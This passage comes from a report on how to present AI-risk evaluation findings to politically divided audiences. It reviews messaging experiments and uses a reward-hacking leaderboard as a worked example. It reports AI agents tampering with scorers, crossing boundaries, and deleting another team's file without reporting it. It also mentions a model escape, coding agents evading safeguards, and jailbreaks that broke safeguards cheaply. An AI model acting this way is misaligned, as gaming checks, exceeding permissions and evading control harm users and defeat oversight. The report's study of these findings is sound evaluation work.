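Lobbying is the best explanation for the canceled ceremony, since several news organizations described the calls and the timing fits. It doesn't explain why Trump signed a similar order 12 days later. It is also a poor explanation for September, when Musk, who had helped stop the May order, was asking for something far more demanding. Nvidia's Huang opposed Musk's request, but crediting whichever lobbyist prevailed could fit any outcome.

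Staff changes may have made the White House more receptive to the evidence on Mythos. Sacks left his post as AI czar in late March, shortly before the announcement, and Bessent took charge of much of the response. But Sacks could still reach the president by phone in May, and his arguments in September resembled Trump's.

The midterm elections gave the White House another reason to act. GZERO Media pointed out in the spring that voters were turning against AI and data centers and feared for their jobs. This could explain why Trump revived the order in June. But if the elections had been the deciding factor, he would probably have been more receptive in September, when the vote was seven weeks away and most voters favored new rules.

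Rivalry with China came up at every stage, in support of opposite conclusions. Anthropic cited it in April as a reason to take Mythos seriously, and Trump cited it in May and September as a reason not to interfere with companies. Concern about China is also hard to distinguish from solution aversion, because falling behind China is the main harm that opponents expect from a slowdown. An official who disbelieves the warning because a slowdown would help China might give the same speech as one who believes it but fears China more.

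These explanations could all be partly true, and there are too few events to estimate how much each contributed. The danger, the evidence, the remedy and the publicity all changed between spring and September, so we can't separate their effects. We would need to know, for example, how Trump would have answered a warning about loss of control paired with a request for 30 days of voluntary testing, or a warning about cyberattacks paired with a request to stop development. The June ban is closest to the second case, but it lasted only weeks and affected one company.

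Researchers could learn more by showing several hundred legislators or their staff the same test result, paired at random with one of several remedies or with none. They should ask whether respondents believe the result before asking what to do about it. An evaluator meeting a single skeptical official can ask whether the official would still doubt the finding if the only response required were to repeat the test. If so, better evidence may help. If not, the disagreement is about the remedy, and the evaluator may not be the right person to argue it.

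## Experiments that tested messages about AI risk

Most of the persuasion experiments described so far were about climate change, vaccines or gun control. Since 2024 a few researchers have tested messages about AI's dangers. They found that a short text can make people take those dangers more seriously, at least for a few minutes, but they learned little about how Democrats and Republicans differ. Nobody appears to have randomly assigned people to read or not read a real evaluation result on its own, which is the experiment an evaluator would most want.

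### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics argue that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments that tested this idea with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The participants were recruited in the United States, except for 1,500 British participants in the second experiment.

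Three groups of participants each saw five headlines with short introductions. One group's headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, another's were about AI's present harms, and the third's were about its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone across the groups.

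The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the increase was 0.31, which was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. They later suspected that their original capability question mixed up how likely a catastrophe is with how bad it would be. The headlines evidently made AI seem more dangerous, but it is hard to tell how much more likely people thought a catastrophe was.

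The experiments found no consistent sign that extinction headlines distracted people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who saw these headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after the same correction. The third experiment repeated the question with more people and found an increase of 0.11, with a margin of error of about 0.29 (calculated from the published *p*-value). A general drop as large as 0.42 is therefore unlikely. People considered present harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had seen.

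These ratings come from individuals, who can easily rate two dangers highly at once, whereas a legislature has to choose which one to spend its time on. A later review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), similarly points out that the finding does not show what happens to funding and to regulators' attention. Hoes and Gilardi balanced their samples by ideology, but their article does not break the results down by party.

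### Jobs and children against extinction

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages about AI risk on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public on AI risk; Blue State, an agency; and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank.

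Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, and the participant picked the most and the least compelling. Each message appeared about 3,500 times in total, and the researchers could rank the messages by how often people picked them as most or least compelling.

Of the six themes tested, jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last overall. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk did worst "across all demographics", but in the main text it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The clearest political difference was on weapons of mass destruction, a theme that appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants.

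A ranking like this has to put something last, even if every message on the list is persuasive. How well an option does also depends on what people compare it with. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters, 57 percent preferred a ban on local data centers when the alternative was a local data center with no AI-specific rules, and 38 percent preferred the ban when the alternative came with safety rules. Messages about extinction might likewise have ranked higher against weaker competitors.

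Three messages are also too few to represent a theme. One message about an AI therapist did badly enough to pull down the average for mental health. Without it, the theme would have scored around zero, meaning people picked its messages as best and worst about equally often. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that theme matters more than wording, but a better-written warning about extinction might have changed the ranking.

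The researchers' own focus groups also suggest that even the most compelling message may not lead people to act politically, for example by calling a senator. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw the danger as a political issue, because they often thought it was up to them to retrain.

### Why a convincing message may change nobody's mind

Asking people whether a message is convincing is different from measuring whether it changes what they believe. People tend to call a message convincing when they already agree with it, and then there is little left for it to change. An invented example shows how the two measures can disagree:

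| Invented figures | Message about jobs | Message about loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Readers who call the message convincing | 70% | 40% |
| People who believe its claim without reading it | 68% | 30% |
| People who believe its claim after reading it | 69% | 37% |
| Change in belief | +1 point | +7 points |

The message about jobs would come first in a ranking test, although the message about loss of control changed seven times as many people's minds. A campaigner who wants to rally people who already agree could still use the ranking, but a tester with a new finding needs to measure how many people change their minds.

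Messages that stir strong feelings may not persuade people either. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,654 American parents either a factual climate report or an AI-written letter in the voice of someone living in the future. In one version, that person was the parent's own child. The letters made parents feel more concern for future generations but had no detectable effect on their support for climate policy or donations to an environmental charity.

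### Longer articles about AI's dangers

A framing experiment conducted in May 2024 and published in the journal Science Communication in 2025 gave about 3,000 Americans a short definition of AI. Some then read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's risks, and others read one on its benefits. Compared with the definition alone, the article on risks lowered people's expectations of AI's effects on daily life by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale and their support for developing AI by 0.67.

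Support for federal regulation rose by only 0.21 points, so people's opinion of the technology changed much more than their opinion of what the government should do, as in the climate consensus experiments. The article on risks also slightly reduced confidence in science's ability to solve problems, which evaluators should want to avoid. The article covered jobs, health care, education, surveillance and more, so we can't tell which part had the effect.

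Hou and colleagues came closest to testing a real evaluation result, using warnings that included part of Anthropic's blackmail report. The 97 people who read the warnings reported less confidence in safety testing afterward, but this drop may not be real. The researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, always in the same order, and the second set may have drawn lower answers regardless of the warnings. Another 718 participants answered the same questions before and after reading neutral articles. Comparing the two groups would have shown whether this had happened, but in analyzing the warnings, the researchers compared the 97 readers only with their own earlier answers.

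The finding that readers saw AI's effect on society as less positive is more reliable, because that question was identical both times. The warnings did not make them hold developers more responsible for harm. The study doesn't report results by party. Across all its groups, 43 percent of participants were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and 26 percent were Republicans or leaned Republican.

### The audience at a Harvard talk

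In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, moderated a conversation with Soares and put counterarguments to him. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of surveying the audience before and after the event.

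Of about 180 people who came, 89 completed both surveys. Their mean estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent, if companies went largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 54 of the 89 did not change their answer. The median rose from 50 to 70 percent, which overstates the change because people chose among seven ranges and the middle ones were 20 points wide, so the median could only move in large jumps.

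People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates most. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about it gave a higher estimate afterwards, and none gave a lower one. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The groups had started with similar estimates, so a lower starting point does not explain the newcomers' increases. Perhaps the others had already heard the arguments and taken them into account.

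The talk probably caused most of the change, since few people would otherwise revise their estimate of human extinction within about an hour. But Soares and Kestin acknowledge that some people may have given the answer they thought was expected after listening to Soares. Forty people answered only the first survey, and any who left because they were unimpressed would be missing from the results.

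The survey provides almost no evidence about how a skeptical audience would respond, because people who think the idea is absurd seldom attend a talk about it. Even before the talk, 93 percent of respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent in a national poll in 2023. The survey also didn't include a question about party, so campaigners could not use it to predict how a Republican or Democratic audience would respond. The results suggest that a longer, two-sided discussion is worth testing properly, for example by inviting a random sample of voters and surveying half of them before the talk and half after it.

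### Whether it matters who delivers the message

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) report a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans that varied both the message and the messenger to separate their effects. Some participants read that AI was good for the environment and others that it was bad, according to either a scientist or a journalist. The rest read nothing. On a scale from −100 to 100, the bad news made participants' views of AI's environmental impact 29 points more negative, and the good news made them 21 points more positive.

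Whether scientists or journalists delivered the news made a significant difference to only one of many outcomes, how much people wanted a refrigerator with AI in it, and that difference could easily be due to chance. Scientists and journalists don't belong to a party in the way a senator does, though, so the result may not apply to politicians.

*How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* (Mitts and Raviv, 2024) describes a preregistered experiment, within a representative American survey, that varied both the content and the source of messages. The messages covered racial bias, job automation and the social effects of language models, which are all closer to present harms than to loss of control. The abstract describes the design but gives no results.

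*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) describes an Institute for Family Studies survey of almost 6,200 Americans, who rated statements by well-known people with the names removed. Sixty percent of voters agreed with Pope Leo XIV that people who build AI should cultivate moral discernment. Forty-four percent agreed with Senator Josh Hawley that AI works against the working man, and 35 percent agreed with David Sacks that the government should cut red tape for AI companies. Removing the names made the ratings fairer to each statement, but we can't tell whether Hawley's name would have won over Republicans or put off Democrats. Showing the names to a random half of participants would have tested the messengers' effect.

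No experiment published by early December 2026 appears to have named a party or a political leader as the source of a message about AI's dangers. The 2026 consensus experiments attributed their messages to scientists and dealt with AI's benefits. This gap is serious because politicians are now taking sides. Matt Levendusky of the Annenberg Public Policy Center says the public "is waiting to see what politicians will do", which suggests that politicians' positions could still have a large influence.

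*Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang, 2026), a trial registered in August, will not fill the gap in the evidence. It asks 600 to 800 people to reflect on their economic or cultural identity before giving their views on AI, and its description mentions no political messenger. With 800 people, it could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more between two identity groups' responses. In the much larger Zika experiment, the global warming story widened the difference between groups by 0.30.

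### How far to trust tests by campaigners

Several of these tests come from organizations with an interest in the results. Seismic wants public action on AI, and the Institute for Family Studies had publicly opposed attempts to stop states from regulating AI. The AI Policy Institute calls its research independent, but its report uses the results to argue for binding oversight.

Trippenbach and colleagues reported that warnings of mortal danger ranked last. This result was unwelcome in a way, because they write that such warnings had moved them to act. But the ranking also supported advice that Seismic had already drawn from an earlier survey, which was to focus on jobs and relationships.

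The wording of a poll's questions is often a bigger problem than its funding. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 84 percent of voters, including 87 percent of Democrats and 82 percent of Republicans, agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should ensure it is addressed. That statement contains two claims, and someone who accepts only one of them has no good way to answer. People also tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements when they aren't offered an alternative. The institute published its full wording, so outsiders can spot such problems.

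The academic experiments are better evidence than the campaigners' tests on whether a message changes beliefs, mainly because most of them included a comparison group. But Hoes and Gilardi collected their data more than two years before the Hugging Face intrusion, and people who have heard of a real escape may respond differently to a headline about one. The campaigners' tests are more recent and closer to the messages people will actually hear, so they are useful for finding wording to test in a proper experiment.

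### Present harms as an introduction to loss of control

Many campaigners now advise starting with AI's effects on jobs or children and raising catastrophic risks later. This could work because people who accept that AI is already causing harm may find it easier to believe that it could cause worse harm. But they may instead remember the part about jobs and forget the rest.

There is some evidence that worry about one harm of AI can spread to views of AI more generally. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, bad news about AI and the environment also lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points, about a third of the effect on their environmental views. But thinking AI is bad for humanity because it uses too much electricity doesn't make someone more likely to believe a test in which a model evaded its operators. Hoes and Gilardi found that people's answers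 about existential and immediate risks formed two separate clusters, which suggests that people think of them as different subjects.

In the Engagious focus groups, conservatives doubted the catastrophic risks until the script included a real incident, so describing a real incident may be more persuasive than opening with present harms.

Opening with jobs could also bring in a partisan argument. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 American and Canadian adults in which Sophie Borwein and colleagues found that beliefs about AI's economic effects already align with political preferences. Battiston and colleagues did find that economic messages about AI reduced polarization, but they deliberately left out any sign of party. If a tester opens with unemployment, readers may still think of party politics.

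Researchers could test whether reading about present harms first changes how people respond to a loss-of-control result by randomly assigning them to read one, both or neither. Detecting a change of 0.2 standard deviations in the result's effect would take roughly 3,100 people. Detecting whether that change differs by the same amount between Democrats and Republicans would take about 12,500, which may be why nobody has done it.

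Talking about jobs and children seems more likely to replace the evidence about loss of control than to make it more credible, though no one has tested this. That may suit a campaigner who only wants regulation, but a law against harmful chatbots for children might not require anyone to test whether a model can escape. An evaluator who wants to start with something familiar would do better to choose a harm that has already happened to ordinary people and is of the same kind as the finding. For example, coding agents have got around safeguards and deleted their users' files, which is also evidence about control.

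## One evaluation result written up for a divided audience

In early December 2026, a security company published results in which one AI model cheated in about half of its test runs and another hardly ever did. The models' makers are famous and some of their leaders are politically controversial, so the result makes a good exercise in writing for a divided audience. Nobody has tested a summary of it on readers, so the advice below draws on experiments about other subjects where they exist and is marked as inference where they don't.

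### What Gray Swan measured

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is a public record of how AI models do on 17 safety tests. One of them covers "reward hacking", which means passing the check on a task while defeating its purpose. For each of 20 models, the company gives the "share of runs in which the agent cheated, mean of 25 scenarios". These are nine of the scores:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
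|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the 25 scenarios took place in 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Gray Swan counted a run as cheating if the agent tampered with the scorer, crossed a boundary it should not have, or reached its goal in a way that undermined the goal. In one run, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

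Because the score is an average across scenarios, very different behavior can produce the same number. A model would score 4 percent if it cheated in every run of one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others, or if it cheated in 4 percent of runs in every scenario. Users could learn to avoid the first model's single weakness, but the second model might cheat at anything. Gray Swan publishes its data by environment, so a writer can check how the cheating was distributed before explaining a score of 4.1 percent.

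### A weak summary and a better one

An invented summary shows how the result could go wrong:

> AI agents cheat up to 63 percent of the time, independent tests reveal. Elon Musk's Grok was among the worst offenders, while OpenAI and Anthropic proved the safest. The findings show that deceptive AI is slipping out of human control and that Congress must act now.

Some of the real coverage had similar faults. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) has a headline that names the two winning companies but gives no figure. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) has a headline that describes open models, which anyone can download, as "faring worst". That may be fair to the tracker as a whole, but closed models had the two highest cheating scores. Faisal wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of scenarios,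 which would be a fifth of one scenario out of the 25 tested. Gray Swan had measured the percentage of runs.

A better version might read:

> The security company Gray Swan gave 20 AI models the same 25 simulated tasks, and the models cheated in 1 to 63 of every 100 runs. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in about 1, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 51 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 63. Scores also varied a lot between models from the same company. "Cheating" here means tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, or meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one simulation, for example, an agent told to free up shared storage deleted a file that another team was using and did not report it. Every model faced the same tasks, so the tasks alone cannot explain the large gaps. Small gaps may be due to chance. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in about 4 runs in 100, but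 its true rate on such tasks could be anywhere from 1 to 8. The test did not measure how often these models cheat in real use, or whether they intend to deceive anyone. Gray Swan says it paid for the tests itself, but it also sells testing to AI developers, and one of its founders leads the safety committee of OpenAI's board. No outside group appears to have repeated this test.

This version is nearly five times as long as the weak one, and many people will read only its first sentence, so that sentence has to be accurate by itself. This is the main reason to put the count and the denominator there. The order is inferred from how people read news, and nobody has tested it on AI results.

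### Counts and denominators

The same agents can seem more or less honest depending on whether a writer reports cheating as a share of successful runs or of all runs. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes a test of 22 models on cybersecurity tasks by the security company Dreadnode. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5 percent of the time, and 37.1 percent of those passes involved cheating, so about 15 percent of all runs passed with cheating. Both cheating figures are correct, but a hostile reader who finds the smaller one will accuse whoever quoted the larger one of exaggerating.

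The advice to write "4 of every 100 runs" comes from research on natural frequencies, which are counts of cases drawn from one whole group. Suppose a checker catches 90 percent of cheating runs but also flags 5 percent of honest ones, and a model cheats in 4 percent of runs. Few people can work out from those percentages what share of flagged runs involved cheating. Counts make this much easier. Out of 1,000 runs, 40 involve cheating, and the checker flags 36 of them. It also flags 48 of the 960 honest runs. So 36 of the 84 flagged runs, or 43 percent, involved cheating.

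McDowell and Jacobs (2017), in *Meta-analysis of the Effect of Natural Frequencies on Bayesian Reasoning*, combined 35 articles on problems of this kind. On average, people answered correctly about 4 percent of the time with probabilities and about 24 percent with natural frequencies, a large improvement that still left most answers wrong. These problems require combining several numbers, whereas Gray Swan's headline result is a single rate, which readers can understand well enough as a percentage. The case for counts in the first sentence is therefore weaker than communication guides tend to suggest. Using the same denominator throughout matters more, since "1 in 125" and "1 in 2" are harder to compare than 1 and 51 in 100, though for a comparison this simple, that advice is partly inference.

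Counts can also alarm people more than percentages. In an experiment by Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), clinicians decided whether to discharge a psychiatric patient. About 41 percent refused when they read the risk of violence as a number of patients out of 100, compared with 21 percent when they read the same risk as a percentage. A writer should therefore use the same format for reassuring and alarming scores. Giving Astra's result as 0.8 percent and Grok's as "51 out of 100" would make the difference seem larger.

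The checker example also matters because somebody has to decide what counts as cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) warns that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable at this, and describes tasks with built-in loopholes, so that software can detect when a model uses one. Gray Swan's own scores offer some reassurance that its method doesn't often flag honest runs. If it did, every model would have a fairly high score, and Astra's is 0.8 percent. False alarms are therefore unlikely to explain much of Grok's 50.9 percent, unless the method errs more often with Grok. The low scores don't show how much cheating the method missed.

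### What the models had to do

How often AI agents cheat depends so much on circumstances that a cheating rate means little unless the task is described too. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. When agents could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent cheated. In networks of 256 agents, only 2 percent of those without a cheating neighbor did. Neither these figures nor Gray Swan's measures how often AI agents cheat in general.

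Instructions also affect how often models cheat. Dreadnode's measure of cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent when Dreadnode listed forbidden behavior and warned that cheating meant failure, although a stricter prompt increased cheating in four models. Anyone summarizing a test should say whether the model was told not to cheat. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them, but this also stops outsiders from reading the exact wording. It could let a known critic inspect the tasks under a confidentiality agreement, or publish a few that it no longer uses. This suggestion is an inference from the dispute over OpenAI's missing instructions after the Hugging Face intrusion.

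The word "cheating" also needs a definition, because some readers will take it to mean lying. *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses the label without necessarily implying deceptive intent. The agent that deleted another team's file may have been careless rather than scheming. Gray Swan lists the test under "loss of control", one of its catastrophic risks, so a campaigner could truthfully write that Grok failed half of a loss-of-control test. But a reader who then learned about the storage example would feel misled. It is better to describe the behavior and let readers decide how close it comes to catastrophe.

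### Stating uncertainty and answering objections

Many communicators fear that admitting uncertainty will reduce people's trust in them. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. Across five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, readers noticed the uncertainty but trusted the numbers and their source only slightly less. Most of the loss came from vague verbal statements, such as that a figure might be higher or lower, and numerical ranges did little harm. None of the figures were about AI, but several were about contested subjects such as immigration, so the finding is a reasonable basis for writing "anywhere from 1 to 8".

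That range comes from Faisal, who gives Claude Opus 5.5 an interval from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. The interval is wide enough that nobody should make much of a difference of two or three points between neighboring models, but the gap between 4 and 51 is large enough to matter.

A later paper, *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (2022), is more directly relevant to skeptical audiences. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues gave British participants either a persuasive message or a balanced one that included risks and uncertainties. People who started out neutral or negative about COVID-19 vaccines or nuclear power found the balanced message more trustworthy. But the persuasive message about nuclear power produced more support for nuclear power, even though readers trusted the message less. A campaigner trying to win a single vote might accept that tradeoff,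 but evaluators publish repeatedly and need people to trust their later results.

*How to Handle Opposing Arguments in Persuasive Messages* (O'Keefe, 1999) reviewed decades of experiments and found that, compared with messages that ignored an objection, those that raised and refuted it were slightly more persuasive, and those that only mentioned it were slightly less persuasive. This is why the better summary follows "the tasks were simulated" with the point that every model faced the same tasks. That point only partly answers the objection, since some models may be better than others at recognizing a test. An evaluator should say so in the full report, and should not invent a refutation for an objection that is correct.

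The better summary also leaves out the call for Congress to act, because the solution aversion experiments suggest that a remedy people dislike can make them doubt the finding.

### Who paid and who repeated the test

Gray Swan pays for its public tests under a written conflict-of-interest policy, according to Faisal, but its customers include companies it ranks. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test models before release, and that Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind were among the sponsors of $300,000 in prizes for a contest it ran this fall. Gray Swan's list of changes for December 2 also mentions a "Meta credit" on the cheating test, but the front page doesn't explain it. A writer should find out what Meta contributed before calling the test independent.

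The more awkward connection is that Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, also leads the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, as Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) noted in September. OpenAI's models took the first four places. There is no evidence that Kolter's role affected the scores, and favoritism toward Gray Swan's customers would not easily explain why a Google model came last. Still, readers who discover the connection later will wonder why nobody mentioned it.

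Disclosure can reduce trust even in sound research. In a 2012 experiment by Kesselheim and colleagues, doctors were less willing to prescribe a drug when they learned that industry had funded the trial, even if the trial was rigorous. Some readers will likewise discount Gray Swan's result more than it deserves. It still seems better to disclose the connection than to let an opponent reveal it, but this is an inference from how trust works elsewhere. Wijk and colleagues set a good example in their investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion by stating that they took no payment from OpenAI but had used about $400,000 worth of its computing credits for free.

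AISI and Dreadnode have also documented AI agents cheating in their own tests, and NIST, the American standards agency, describes such cheating as a problem for evaluations. This makes the general finding more believable, though none of the three repeated Gray Swan's test. The research organization FAR.AI didn't repeat it either, though its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) could be mistaken for a replication because the same companies did well. FAR.AI tested whether outsiders could make a model help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. But a model that resists such attackers can still cheat when it works for its owner.

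### Company names

Naming companies brings politics into a nonpolitical result. OpenAI's reputation differs by party, and many people will read a sentence about Grok as being about Elon Musk. The weak summary makes this worse by naming Musk and leaving out Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored higher than Grok.

Removing the names would be a mistake, because buyers need to know which model to avoid and developers need to be able to dispute their scores. The better summary makes the names less prominent by opening with the range across 20 models before giving examples from four companies, including the highest score. It names models before drawing any conclusion about companies, since the scores do not support a simple company ranking. Claude Opus 5 cheated more often than Gemini 4 Neon, and Google's own models ranged from 8.0 to 62.8 percent. A full table sorted by score would protect Gray Swan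 from the charge of cherry-picking examples. This advice about names is inference. An experiment could test it by giving half of the readers the real names and the other half "Model A" and "Model B".

### An experiment on the better summary

A test of the better summary could vary only who presents it. Equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans would read the same text, with each reader randomly assigned an introduction by a Republican or a Democratic member of Congress. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, who sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act together, would be natural choices. If both agreed to present it, the researchers would not have to invent an endorsement.

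Readers would first answer questions that have correct answers, such as in how many runs out of 100 Grok 4.7 cheated, and whether the test shows how often Grok cheats for real customers. They would then say whether they think the result is accurate. Policy questions would come last so that they could not influence the other answers.

The main comparison is between people who saw a messenger from their own party and people who saw one from the other party. Researchers usually want 80 percent power at the 5 percent level. This means that the study would detect a real effect of the chosen size 80 times out of 100, and would report an effect 5 times out of 100 if there were none. The number of people needed in each group is:

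n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group who accept the result, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the bell curve for the 5 percent level and 80 percent power. If about half of the readers accept the result and the messenger makes a difference of 5 points, each p(1 − p) is about 0.25:

n = 7.84 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,570

The study needs about 1,570 people in each group, or 3,140 in all.

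It takes far more people to learn whether a same-party messenger helps 5 points more among Republicans than among Democrats. The researchers would then be comparing two differences, each with its own chance error, across four groups:

n = 7.84 × (4 × 0.25) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 3,140 per group

Four such groups come to about 12,500 people. With only 3,140 in total, the study could reliably detect a difference between the parties only if it were at least about 10 points, which is larger than most effects in this field. Researchers who can't afford 12,500 participants should preregister the average effect as their main test.

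Two more groups of 1,570 would be worth the money. One would read the better summary from Gray Swan with no politician, to test whether adding a politician helps. The other would read the weak summary from Gray Swan, to test whether the rewriting helps.

The better summary works if readers of both parties understand the number, accept it at similar rates whoever presents it, and don't conclude that Grok cheats half of its users. It should not have to frighten people more, and it fails if it spreads that mistake, even if it also raises belief in the result.

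### When tailoring becomes manipulation

An experiment like this might show that different audiences respond to different versions, and an evaluator would then have to decide how far to use that knowledge. The evaluator could tell Democrats that Elon Musk's Grok cheated in 51 of every 100 runs, and tell readers who think Google is biased against conservatives that Google's Gemini cheated in 63. Both statements are true, and each gives its audience a culprit it may already dislike, but they work because readers do not know what the evaluator left out.

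Evaluators can test a change made for a particular audience by asking whether they could explain it to those readers without spoiling its effect. Using a banking example because the readers work in a bank passes this test, as does answering an objection that the audience usually raises. Leaving out Google's score because the readers like Google fails it. The finding, its limits and the list of funders should be the same in every version, since readers need them in order to disagree.

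Same-party messengers are harder to judge because some of their influence comes from loyalty. If a senator reads the report, questions the testers and is convinced, her voters learn that someone with their values looked for a flaw and did not find one. Reading out a script she has not checked would give them no reason to believe the result except her party. The evaluator can ask messengers to examine the evidence before endorsing it, and can disclose any payment or help with the wording.

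Audiences compare versions, particularly when a journalist or a rival shows them both. The direct harm is a loss of trust in the next result, as happened to *Nature* among Trump supporters who learned that it had endorsed Biden. No experiment has measured this loss for tailored AI reports, so an evaluator cannot weigh it precisely against a gain of a few points. The evaluator can limit the damage by publishing every version on one page beside the full table, and by dropping any version it would not want the other party to read.
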